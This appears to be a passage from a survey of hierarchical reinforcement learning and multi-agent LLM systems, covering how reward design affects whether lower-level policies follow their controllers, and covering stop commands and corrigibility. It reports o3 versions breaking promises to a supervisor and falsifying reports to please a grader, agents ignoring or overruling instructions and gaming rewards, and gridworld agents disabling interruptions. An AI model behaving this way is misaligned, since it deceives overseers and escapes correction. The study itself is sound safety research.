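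The network scores the actions by multiplying w by a second matrix, which depends only on what the sub-policy has observed. Because there is no bias, if a tester reverses all the recent subgoals and keeps everything else the same, every score changes sign and the most likely action becomes the least likely.

Neither property guarantees compliance. If the subgoals that arise in play have something in common, the network can treat the common part as a constant, which in effect restores the missing bias. In the invented coin-and-door example, the first entry of w was 1 under both subgoals, and the sub-policy used it to give the coin a score of 5 every time.

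Some changes to the subgoal may have no effect. The list w has 16 entries and the subgoal has many more, so different subgoals can produce the same w. Training also adjusts M to increase whatever reward the sub-policy earns. If most of that reward comes from the task, M may end up keeping only the parts of the subgoal that help earn points.

### Rewarding behaviour that reveals the skill

A designer can also reward responsiveness directly, as Yang and colleagues did in a simulated ball game. Teams of three play against a scripted opponent, and each player's controller picks one of four skills every 10 steps. A network called the decoder predicts which skill the controller picked, and each player's goal reward is the probability the decoder gives to the correct skill.

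The decoder does not receive the other players' positions, so a player has to reveal the skill through its own behaviour. The decoder also uses changes in position instead of the positions themselves, because otherwise two skills could both consist of standing still in different parts of the field.

The task-reward share β starts at 1.0 and falls by 0.01 each time the team wins more than 70% of a set of 20 evaluation games, down to a minimum of 0.6. A training run has about 500 such evaluations, and the team has to pass 40 of them for β to reach 0.6.

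β probably did not get that far. The finished teams won 46% of their test games, and a team of that strength would pass an evaluation less than 1% of the time. If results during training were similar, β fell only a few times. Yang and colleagues also found that a threshold of 70% gave better and more stable results than one of 40%. They explain that with a low threshold, a lucky evaluation can change the weights before the players have adapted. A high threshold also keeps more weight on the task reward, which could be another reason for the better results.

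The lower level seemed to need some task reward. A version whose lower level earned only the decoder's reward won fewer games than the other versions. That reward encouraged players to behave differently under each skill, whether or not the behaviour was useful.

In the full version, the skills developed distinct roles. Over 100 test games, players scored the most goals under one skill, took the most shots under another, and stole the ball most often under a third. Under the fourth, they mainly moved up the field to start an attack.

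However, these counts come from ordinary play, in which the controller picks skills to suit the situation. Players mostly used the stealing skill when the other side had the ball, the only time a steal is possible. Some of the difference between skills would therefore appear even if the sub-policy ignored the skill and reacted only to the game.

The team also ran a test that avoids this problem, by fixing one player's skill for whole games:

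| Skill of one player | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by its controller as usual | 46% | 39% |
| Always the defensive skill | 43% | 42% |
| Always the attacking skill | 45% | 41% |

The differences are within the margin of error, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the team maintained its performance. This doesn't establish that a player can be directed from outside, because a player that ignored the fixed skill and played as usual would also have left the results unchanged. Counting that player's own steals and shots would have shown whether it followed the skill.

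Ahmad and colleagues change the weights in the opposite direction for an agent that cooks soup with a partner in the game Overcooked. The sub-policy earns the task reward plus λ times a skill reward. λ falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.05, so β rises from 0.5 to about 0.95. The skill reward is high when the agent reaches states similar to those it reached under the same skill with other partners, and different from those it reached under other skills.

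They start with a strong skill reward because task reward alone tends to make all the skills converge on similar behaviour. Their agent outscored HiPT, an earlier system whose lower level earned only task reward, in all five kitchens they tried. It also did better with human partners, averaging 118 compared with HiPT's 80 in a small kitchen where the players often get in each other's way. The two systems also reward their controllers differently, so the lower level's reward may not account for the whole gain.

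As in the ball game, the evidence that the skills differ comes mainly from ordinary play. The agent behaved similarly each time it used the same skill and differently when it used another. But the controller also tended to pick the same skill when the human partner behaved similarly, so the situations were similar too.

It is unclear which schedule better keeps the sub-policy following its controller. At β = 0.95, ignoring the skill barely reduces the sub-policy's reward, and distinctions it learned early in training could fade by the end. A schedule that finishes with more weight on the skill reward would better preserve these distinctions, provided the weight actually changes.

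### Passing the task reward down through the controller

Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, give the lower level a task signal based on the controller's own estimates. In their system, HAAR, the controller picks one of six skills and the sub-policy carries it out for k steps. At each of those steps, the sub-policy earns

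r = [R + γV(s′) − V(s)] / k

R is the task reward collected over the k steps. V(s) and V(s′) are the controller's estimates of the future return at the start and end of those steps. The quantity in square brackets estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than the controller's initial estimate.

Suppose k is 10, γ is 0.99, and a robot in a maze walks from a place where the controller's value estimate is 20 to one where it is 25, without collecting any reward. Each step earns (24.75 − 20)/10 = 0.475. The sub-policy can therefore learn from every stretch of the route, although the maze gives a reward only at the end. The formula would also favour the far door, the better exit, in Dietterich's two-door room, because the controller's estimate is higher beyond it.

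Li and colleagues prove that when the sub-policy improves on this reward, the whole agent's task return improves too. The proof assumes that training reliably improves each level on its own objective, that only one level changes at a time, and that the discount rates are close to 1. In practice, they updated both levels from the same data. This was about twice as fast as updating them in turn and reached the same success rate in the ant maze.

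The proof does not guarantee that the lower level follows the controller, because the chosen skill does not appear in the formula. If the controller picks a skill that normally turns the robot left, and the robot turns right into a more promising corridor, it earns the same reward as if the controller had asked for a right turn. The incentives are close to those at β = 1, but with faster feedback.

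In HAAR, the sub-policy stays responsive to the controller because it senses only the robot's own body, while the controller also senses the walls and the goal. The chosen skill is the sub-policy's only information about where to go. According to Li and colleagues, this stops the agent from using the same skill for everything. They also set a minimum skill length, 10 steps in the ant tasks, so that skills cannot shrink to single actions. Dayan and Hinton combined information hiding with reward hiding, but HAAR suggests that information hiding can keep a lower level responsive even when its reward comes entirely from the task.

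Li and colleagues trained a robot ant in a maze, then tested its skills one at a time. The ant walked forward under one skill and turned right under another. Training had changed what the skills did, because the reward doesn't require a skill to keep producing the same behavior. A person who had learned to direct the ant before this training would have had to relearn some of the skills.

Hiding the surroundings is not always practical, since a robot that has to step over obstacles needs to see them. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, use a similar task signal with a sub-policy that knows its position and also earns an ordinary goal reward. A learned model predicts the next state, the controller's value estimate scores it, and training shifts the sub-policy towards actions that lead to higher scores.

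This signal is meant to keep the sub-policy out of dead ends. It made learning more stable in two mazes, and a somewhat larger weight also made learning faster. Wang and colleagues warn that too large a weight may restrict exploration, and they recommend values between 0.00005 and 0.0005. These values are not comparable to β because the two terms have different scales. The signal can also create a new kind of conflict, in which the controller directs the robot to one place while the controller's own value estimate draws the sub-policy to another.

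### Setting a minimum level of compliance

With a fixed β, the designer has to guess which weight will produce enough compliance. Constrained training works the other way round: the designer specifies the compliance, and the algorithm finds the weight. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≥ κ

where J is the expected task return of the sub-policy π, C is its compliance rate, and κ is the required minimum, such as 0.9. The usual method is to turn the constraint into an adjustable term in a formula called the Lagrangian:

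L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ · (C(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the sub-policy to increase L. It also raises λ when compliance is below κ and lowers it when compliance is above. At any moment, the sub-policy is maximising task return plus λ times compliance, which is the mixture with β = 1/(1+λ).

The weight λ can then adapt to the scale of the rewards. Suppose a coin is worth 1 in task reward and reaching the door counts as 1 in compliance. The door is the better choice when λ is above 1, so a fixed λ of 2 is enough. If the coin's value later rises to 100, a sub-policy with λ fixed at 2 will learn to take the coin. With an adjustable λ, compliance drops at first, but λ then rises past 100 and further training restores compliance.

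However, if 8% of cases involve a conflict, a sub-policy can disobey in all of them and still meet a 90% minimum for average obedience. Because it is also maximising task return, it has an incentive to use its permitted disobedience where that increases return most. A designer who cares about conflicts therefore needs to set a separate minimum for them.

Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, use a constraint of this kind, although theirs limits a distance instead of a compliance rate. Their system, QDAC, trains simulated walking robots. A command z describes average behaviour, such as a velocity or the share of the time each foot should touch the ground. The task reward is for moving forward fast without wasting energy, and the robot's average behaviour has to stay within a distance δ of the command. The sub-policy maximises

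(1−λ) · V − λ · ‖predicted average behaviour − z‖

V is the expected task return and λ lies between 0 and 1, so 1−λ plays the role of β. A separate network sets λ for each pair of state and command. It learns to raise λ where the predicted behaviour misses the command by more than δ, and to lower it elsewhere. This lets the robot give more weight to the command in situations where it tends to stray, which makes the loophole smaller.

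The prediction covers the future average because some commands can't be satisfied in a single step. For example, a foot that should touch the ground 60% of the time is either on or off the ground at any moment. Versions that compared each step with the command could only follow foot-contact commands that kept each foot always on or always off the ground.

Some velocity commands conflict directly with the task, because the robot earns reward for moving forward but a command can specify any speed from 5 metres per second forwards to 5 metres per second backwards. QDAC learned to walk backwards on command, while three competing methods did not. A version with a fixed λ earned a similar amount of task reward but covered a smaller range of commands, with gaps at the extremes. It also did worse on jumping commands, which needed a heavy weight on the command. This comparison is some of the best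 evidence that an adjustable weight helps a sub-policy follow instructions that reduce its task reward.

Practice with varied commands probably helped too. Grillotti and colleagues picked the training commands at random, so about half of the velocity commands pointed backwards. A controller trained on the task reward would rarely have given such commands. The team later added a controller that had to steer a robot ant around a wall. The controller earned reward for moving forward but had to go sideways to get past the wall, and QDAC's skills worked better on this task than those of the other methods.

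This method handles impossible commands poorly. If the robot cannot get within δ of a command, λ keeps rising towards 1, so the task reward almost stops counting and the command is still not met. Designers must also define in advance which features of behaviour a command can refer to. Average behaviour is a more natural target for walking than for reaching a particular place before a deadline. Grillotti and colleagues name Atari games as a direction for future work, so nobody yet knows how the method would handle a command to reach a key in Montezuma's Revenge.

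### Changing what the controller asks for

Compliance also depends on which subgoals the controller picks. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, train the sub-policy on goal reward alone and give the controller a share in its success. In their method, CHER, the controller maximises

task return + λ · (the sub-policy's goal return)

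When a controller is trained only on task return, its training signal does not distinguish a bad subgoal from one that the sub-policy failed to carry out. CHER therefore calculates how a small change in the subgoal would affect the sub-policy's expected reward, and uses the result to adjust the controller.

In a task where a robot ant collects apples and avoids bombs, the best return was 4.10 with CHER and 3.04 without the extra term, and the sub-policy's goal return improved too. CHER also learned to control automated cars on a simulated motorway so that traffic jams did not spread, which the ordinary two-level agent failed to do. Small values of λ, between 0.005 and 0.02, worked best. Larger values slowed or stopped training, with little further gain in goal return.

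In *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) train the controller and sub-policy to adapt to each other. They measure progress toward a subgoal by dividing the agent's final distance from it by the initial distance. An agent that starts 10 units away and ends 3 units away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 for an agent that starts 5 units away and ends 2 units away. A high ratio counts against both the controller and the sub-policy during training.

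Luo and colleagues' full method did best in two tasks with a robot ant. Adapting only the controller worked better than adapting only the sub-policy. If the penalty on the controller was too large, the controller favored reachable subgoals so strongly that it explored less. Luo and colleagues use "responsive" to mean that each level adjusts to the other's abilities. Their sub-policy earned no task reward, so the experiments did not test whether it would follow a subgoal that led away from that reward.

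Methods like these can raise compliance without teaching the sub-policy to follow a subgoal that conflicts with the task reward. Suppose a sub-policy that also earns task reward always goes to the coin when told to, but goes to the door only 10% of the time when told to. If the controller picks each subgoal half the time, compliance is 55%. If the controller learns to pick the coin 95% of the time, compliance rises to 95.5%, even though the sub-policy hasn't changed. Swapping the subgoal from "coin" to "door" would show that the sub-policy still usually ignores the door subgoal.

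Adapting the controller could make the problem worse. In Manenti and Iannelli's formal model, the controller's policy determines which subgoals the sub-policy receives. If the controller learns to avoid subgoals that the sub-policy ignores, the sub-policy gets even less practice during training at following subgoals that conflict with the task reward.

Several recent systems take the same general approach, including Srivastava and Jerath's controller, which earns a bonus for subgoals with predictable outcomes. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes another, for a robot whose planner produces a series of images for the lower level to reach. If the two levels learn separately from fixed recordings, the planner may set subgoals the lower level cannot reach. The method therefore lets the robot attempt the task, keeps the successful attempts,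 and retrains both levels on them. The planner learns to propose subgoals like the ones the robot reached, and the lower level learns the actions that succeeded under the planner's plans.

The method selects attempts based on whether the task succeeded. If the robot skipped a subgoal and still finished the task, retraining could teach the lower level to skip that subgoal again.

*HERAKLES* (2025) is designed to shift work to the lower level. Its controller is a language model that picks subgoals for a learned sub-policy and is penalised for each decision. This encourages the controller to hand over longer stretches of behaviour once the sub-policy can manage them, until a simple goal needs only one decision. Each subgoal lasts until the sub-policy achieves it or reaches a step limit. Fewer decisions give the controller fewer chances to change course, so even a sub-policy that followed every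 subgoal would be slower to redirect.

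## Language-model agents and robots that take instructions from a higher level

In HERAKLES, a language model picks subgoals for a small learned policy. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 use large pretrained models at the lower level too. These models can often follow instructions in ordinary language before they work under a controller, so the question is whether later training preserves that ability. Some of the evidence comes from two-level systems. The rest comes from single models that take instructions from a person, so it applies to sub-policies only by analogy.

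### How an orchestrator hands out work

In a team of language models, the controller is usually an *orchestrator*, a model that splits a task into parts and gives each part to a *subagent*, which is another model or a copy of the same one. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models do this, lists what the orchestrator specifies for each subagent: its role, underlying model, available tools, and a prompt with its subtask and any background. The subagents can work in parallel, and the orchestrator combines the results they report.

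The subgoal is a prompt, which can specify far more than a patch of the screen can. For example, an orchestrator might ask for a company's 2024 revenue in euros, taken only from the annual report. The orchestrator can also leave the wider task out of the prompt, which is a form of Dayan and Hinton's information hiding.

These teams can be large. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6.

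Suppose the designers train every member of a team on whether the final answer is correct, so β = 1 for the subagents. An orchestrator sends four subagents to look up four revenue figures. One looks up the wrong year, but the orchestrator notices and finds the right figure elsewhere. Because the final answer is correct, all four subagents earn the full reward, and training makes the mistake more likely as well as the correct lookups. If the final answer is wrong, the three subagents that did their jobs lose reward too.

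Moonshot's engineers cite this problem in their technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), as one reason they trained only the orchestrator. The other reason they give is that training both levels together is unstable.

### When both levels learn from the final answer

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained both levels on mathematics problems. The controller writes a plan. The lower level receives the problem and the plan, is prompted to follow the instructions precisely, and writes the solution. It earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for a wrong answer not in that format. This reward does not depend on following the plan, so apart from the formatting penalty, β is 1. The controller earns the average correctness of the solutions, with a penalty if it reveals an answer.

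In the basic version, the controller writes one plan per problem, and training updates one level while the other stays fixed. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the two levels together averaged 53.1% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 50.5% for a single model trained on correct answers and 50.8% for a single model that wrote its own plan first. The two levels also scored higher with two Llama models, by a little over one point each.

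The scores do not show how often the lower level followed its plan, but a plan did help in one published example, where the model had to count the whole-number points strictly inside a rectangle. Without a plan, the model counted all the points and subtracted those on the boundary, but it counted the corners twice and got 59. Given a plan to count only the interior points, it got the correct answer, 63.

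In a theoretical analysis, Wan and colleagues note that if both levels adapt at the same time, they could settle into a pattern where the controller gives incorrect instructions and the lower level disregards them and solves the problem anyway. Unlike the listener in Ahilan and Dayan's game, the lower level sees the whole problem, so it has the information it would need to do this.

A further experiment changed only the controller's reward. The controller now earned the share of solutions that agreed on the most common answer, instead of a reward for correctness. If six out of eight solutions gave the answer 12, it earned 0.75 whether or not 12 was right. The controller began to write out detailed solutions, often including the final answer, which is an easy way to make solutions agree. The lower level then started checking the controller's work, and one sentence that typically introduced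 such a check became 30 times as common.

Wan and colleagues call this a role reversal. The lower level's prompt and reward had not changed, and under that reward it had good reason to treat a proposed solution as evidence to check rather than as an order. Changing the controller's incentives can therefore change how the lower level uses the instructions it receives.

Some controllers stopped giving instructions. In another test, the controller could break the problem down, rewrite it, or leave the instruction empty. A controller with 1 billion parameters soon settled on leaving it empty, which carried the least risk of a formatting penalty. One with 8 billion parameters learned to break down or rewrite harder problems.

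Zhang and colleagues studied the "lazy" reasoning agent in a version of ReMA where the two levels exchange several messages. Both levels share one set of network weights, and only their prompts give them different roles. The reasoning agent's influence eventually fell almost to zero, but it still responded to its controller, the planner, often by copying its messages. A lower level can evidently be very responsive to its controller and still do almost none of the work.

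Zhang and colleagues changed the training. They removed the formula that favoured short conversations, rewarded each message for its influence on the next, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier messages and restart from the planner's instructions. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
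| Single model, trained on correct answers | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Original two-level version | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two-level version with the three changes | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Wan and colleagues' one-plan version had done better than a single model, but the original pair did worse than a single model here, perhaps because the several-message version is harder to train. Wan and colleagues also found that some settings made this version produce long repetitions or empty replies.

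Like the decoder reward in Yang and colleagues' ball game, the influence reward encourages messages that have an effect but doesn't check that they follow the controller's instructions. A reasoning agent that overruled the plan and changed the course of the conversation would earn a high influence reward.

The effect of a task reward also depends on where the designers measure success. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a search agent that first earned reward when its own answer was correct. It came to pass over more informative documents in favor of shallow ones with an answer it could easily copy. In a second stage, it earned reward only when a separate, frozen model could answer correctly from the documents it had found. Both rewards depend on a correct answer, but the second measures how well the search agent does its job for the rest of the system.

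### Instructions given to a single model

Research on single models separates the effects of different kinds of training more clearly. The user's instruction corresponds to the subgoal, and the reward for a correct answer corresponds to the task reward. The analogy is only partial, because these models have no controller and the instructions concern the form of the answer, not a step towards it.

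In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote 420 mathematics prompts, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. They tested 23 models trained for long reasoning. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in 50.7% of the prompts.

They then trained several smaller models themselves. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

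| Further training | Followed every instruction | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation of a larger model's correct solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reward for correct answers | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reward for correct answers, plus a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Training with a reward for correct answers reduced the number of prompts on which the model followed instructions from 67 to 44. Imitation training, which used no reward, reduced it more, to 33. This is probably because neither kind of training did much to reinforce following instructions about commas or language. The three other starting models changed by at most nine prompts under any kind of training, so most of the evidence for a large effect comes from this one model.

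Long reasoning seems to be a separate reason that models miss instructions. Fu and colleagues took trained models and repeated the instruction at the end of their reasoning, just before the answer. This raised the share of prompts in which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model had received no further training, so it must already have been able to follow many of the instructions it had missed. Another model, trained on correct answers with its responses capped at about 1,000 tokens, followed every instruction in 19.0% of prompts, compared with 14.3% when the cap was about 8,000 tokens.

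A subagent that gets one prompt and then works for hundreds of steps might well have this problem, whereas an Atari sub-policy has no close equivalent because it receives the subgoal again at every step.

*ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in. The best open model tested complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces, and compliance was lower on harder problems. These results come from finished models, so they can't show which part of training caused the low compliance.

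### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created a direct conflict between the source of reward and the people in charge. They used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The *grader* is the automatic process that scores the model's output during such a run.

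The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

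Both copies then worked on a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke it when they had the grader rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

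A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model followed the grader more often in all three kinds of conflict. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was strong in some tests and mixed in others.

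The size of the shift also varies widely between models. For one of the style choices, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b but only 2 points in Kimi K2.5. After training that taught the models to cheat on tests, the shifts rose to 86 and 15 points.

o3's situation resembles a sub-policy's in that training rewards one thing while the people in charge may want another, and the difference shows in behaviour only when the two conflict. The method also resembles the swap test, since it keeps the task fixed and changes one input to the decision. But o3 has no controller above it, and it received the leadership's wishes as background knowledge rather than as a subgoal.

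A more important difference is how the reward affects behaviour. An ordinary sub-policy adjusts to the rewards it receives and needs no information about their source. If the designers change the reward, its behaviour changes only after more training on the new one. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after training on descriptions of the grader, without earning any reward from that grader. If a subagent had the same tendency, a document describing how its work would be scored might be enough to make it depart from its instructions.

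More practice with conflicts can teach a sub-policy to follow its subgoal if the reward favours doing so. But Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that tracks what its grader rewards could earn full reward in the same training by learning that this grader now rewards obedience. It might then behave differently when it expected a different grader or none.

### Robots that can guess the instruction

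Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action policy*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In a two-level robot, a planning model supplies the instruction, for example "put the bowl on the stove". Most tests give the policy its instruction directly, without a planner, so they test a possible lower level outside a hierarchy. These policies learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, with no task reward or goal reward.

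LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, can show when such a policy uses its instruction. In the Object group, each task has its own collection of objects, so the policy can tell what to fetch from the scene alone. In the Goal group, ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction shows which one to do. The Spatial group falls between the Object and Goal groups, because its tasks share a goal and differ in where the objects start.

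Three teams changed the instruction while the task stayed the same. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers seven kinds of change, including rewording the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests with unreadable instructions, and *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a test that replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something".

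| Instruction | Policy | Object | Spatial | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | OpenVLA-OFT | 99.0% | 80.5% | 53.2% |
| Unreadable | One policy trained on all of LIBERO's task groups | 100% | 82–86% | 10% |
| "Do something" | π0 with an added steering method | 96.2% | 79.0% | 5.4% |

With an unreadable instruction, the robot succeeded every time in the Object group and 10% of the time in the Goal group. The Goal group has ten tasks, so a robot that always did the same one would also succeed 10% of the time.

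The measure of information from the previous section explains why. The information that the action carries about the instruction, given the scene, can never exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene:

I(A; G | S) ≤ H(G | S)

In the Object group, the scene determines the instruction, so the right-hand side is zero. A policy that ignores the instruction can copy the demonstrations as well as one that uses it, so training does not favor using it. In the Goal group, the ten tasks are equally likely, so the right-hand side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignored the instruction would fail to match most of the demonstrations.

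This is the rare-conflict cause of neglect, but here no task reward gave the robot an incentive to ignore its instruction. The scene and the instruction never disagreed in training, so the policy could rely on either.

*LangForce* (2026) calls this a "vision shortcut" and describes a training method meant to prevent it. Its experiments used 40,000 samples to measure how confidently a model predicts the instruction from the images alone. In the Goal group, ordinary training made the model too confident about which objects the instruction named, although the images did not contain enough information to identify them.

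Not every policy ignores its instructions. The policy π0.5 succeeded in only 62–72% of Object tasks when the instruction was unreadable, compared with 97–100% for OpenVLA-OFT, so π0.5 relied on the words to some extent. That alone doesn't show it would follow a different instruction. A stricter test would ask it to fetch another object in the same scene.

High scores on reworded instructions should be read with the same caution. A robot should do the same thing when only the wording changes, so a policy can pass by understanding both versions or by ignoring them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations had a 91.2% success rate under language changes in LIBERO-Plus and 87.8% across all seven kinds of change. These figures show that the policy is reliable, but they are weak evidence that an instruction can redirect it.

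*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a two-level design in which a high-level planner interprets the user's sentence, so different wordings never reach the network that controls the movements. This design scored 18.3 points higher on LIBERO-Plus overall than the most similar earlier one. That score does not establish whether the lower network would follow a subtask that the scene made unlikely.

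### What freezing the lower level secures

A designer who fears that training will spoil the lower level can stop training it. Moonshot did this with K2.5. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from earlier in its training, and only the orchestrator learns. It treats whatever the subagents return as observations, in the same way that an Atari agent treats the next screen. The orchestrator's reward is

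r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create many subagents without dividing the work usefully, so r_finish rewards it when subagents complete their subtasks. The last term, r_perf, depends on how well the whole task turned out. The team reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only this task reward remains by the end.

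On broad searches that require many separate pieces of information, the team of agents reached an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy and completeness) of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These results do not compare frozen subagents with trained ones, so they do not show whether freezing the subagents reduced performance.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) placed a controller over a single network that had learned to predict the next item in a sequence, which is a form of imitation. The controller changes the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, rather than sending it written instructions. The controller learns which changes are useful through reinforcement learning.

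The method is meant to improve exploration. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a model explores by varying one token at a time, and these small variations rarely add up to a new plan. Changing the activations can alter a longer stretch of behaviour. The researchers found that their method learned from sparse rewards where the standard method failed.

This controller is harder to ignore than one that sends a prompt, because its choice becomes part of the lower network's computation. As with FeUdal Networks, this guarantees that the controller influences the result, but the result may still not be what the controller needs.

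Both designs freeze the lower level, so training the controller on the task reward cannot teach the lower level to bypass the controller. Freezing also keeps the lower level's response to a given instruction in a given situation the same, apart from any randomness in its output, which makes it easier for the controller to learn what each instruction does. Moonshot gave up some of this stability for speed by training the orchestrator with small subagents first and then switching to larger ones.

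The main drawback of freezing the lower level is that it can't learn anything new. If the task needs a skill the lower level lacks, the controller has to manage without it. For example, HIRO did worse on the harder navigation tasks when its sub-policy was frozen.

Freezing a sub-policy also preserves its existing faults. A robot policy that learned to ignore its instruction in certain scenes will keep ignoring it, however well the planner above it learns. A frozen subagent may have earned a lot of task reward before it joined the team, and it keeps any habits it learned that way. Early in training, K2.5's reward for completed subtasks encourages the orchestrator to avoid instructions that fail, but it does not make the subagents more responsive to instructions.

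## What this means for people who direct the agent from the top

In most of the systems described so far, a trained controller picks the subgoals. A person could pick them instead, or leave the controller running and replace a subgoal now and then. If the sub-policy only carries out subgoals, this should be enough to control the whole agent, because whoever sets the subgoals decides what the agent does.

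The argument has three premises:

- The goal reward measures what the person meant by the subgoal.
- The sub-policy can achieve the subgoal, even if the trained controller rarely picked it.
- The sub-policy earns no other reward.

The first two can fail even if designers don't share the task reward with the sub-policies. In the pixel-control agent of Dilokthanakul and colleagues, a person might pick the patch over a ladder to make the character climb, but the character might jump on the spot instead. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask how a system can get one of its parts to "do X" as opposed to "convince the wider system that I'm doing X".

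When sub-policies also earn the task reward, the third premise no longer holds, even if the other two do. A person directing the agent from the top can still choose among subgoals but cannot change β or move the points. Their influence depends on how the goal reward compares with the points within the sub-policy's reach.

### An empty subgoal is not a stop command

A person who wanted the pixel-control agent to stop might well choose its null option. Dilokthanakul and colleagues call it a "no-op", a term that Atari researchers also use for leaving the joystick alone. But it only sets the goal reward to zero, which leaves

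r = β·r_task + (1−β)·0 = β·r_task

While the null option lasts, the sub-policy receives only a scaled-down task reward, so it has much the same incentives as a flat agent trained to maximize that reward.

The null option can even make the agent pursue points more. In the earlier example of a key 20 steps away, leaving the patch to take the key first gave a higher return only when β was above about 0.61. Under the null option, it does so at any β above 0. A sub-policy with β = 0.5 that would have stayed in its patch now gets a higher return by going for the key.

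Neither the null option at β = 0 nor an all-zero subgoal in FeUdal Networks would make the agent stop. The null option gives every action the same value while it lasts, so the agent does whatever its training happened to produce. The all-zero subgoal would soon give every action the same score, so the agent would move at random.

A subgoal such as "stand still" would be better, but it would still have to compete with the key. A real stop command has to work whatever the sub-policy's reward favours. The simplest kind replaces the sub-policy's actions from outside, for example by leaving the joystick alone at every step. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, designers can make any policy interruptible this way. They also have to choose a safe replacement action, because a game continues while the character stands still, and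 a walking robot may fall if its motors cut out.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) counts an off switch as working in a given state if the agent ends up off after it waits and the human answers "off". The null option fails this test because the character keeps playing.

Interruptions can also affect what the agent learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for ways to keep an agent from learning to prevent interruptions or to seek them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test of this, in which the agent's path to a goal crosses a tile where an interruption ends half of its attempts. The agent can disable the interruptions by pressing a button first.

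Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the detour to the button reduces the reward by 0.1. A method that counts the interruptions values the direct route at 0.5 and the detour at 0.9, so the agent learns to press the button. Q-learning values each state by the best action available there, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. It therefore values the direct route at 1, and the agent doesn't learn to press the button. Policy-gradient methods count the interruptions, although a simple modification can sometimes fix this. The Atari agent learns with a policy-gradient method, so it would probably need such a modification.

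The controller in a two-level agent also learns, so if a person often stops the agent while a particular subgoal is active, the controller earns little reward under that subgoal and may learn to avoid it. Designers could prevent this by excluding the interrupted periods from the controller's training.

A stop command also has to reach every part of the system. One of the requirements *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists for an agent that accepts shutdown is that any new agents it creates must accept shutdown too. If a person stops an orchestrator that has already started 100 subagents, the subagents may keep working.

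### Watching the subgoals

A person who does not set the subgoals could still monitor them. In Director, the world model can turn each subgoal into an image. When Hafner and colleagues did this for the survival game Crafter, the images showed larger stocks of wood and stone for the sub-policy to collect. As night fell, the images showed a small cave or island where the character could hide from monsters. The researchers suggest that such images may help people audit failures and sometimes intervene in time, but they did not test this.

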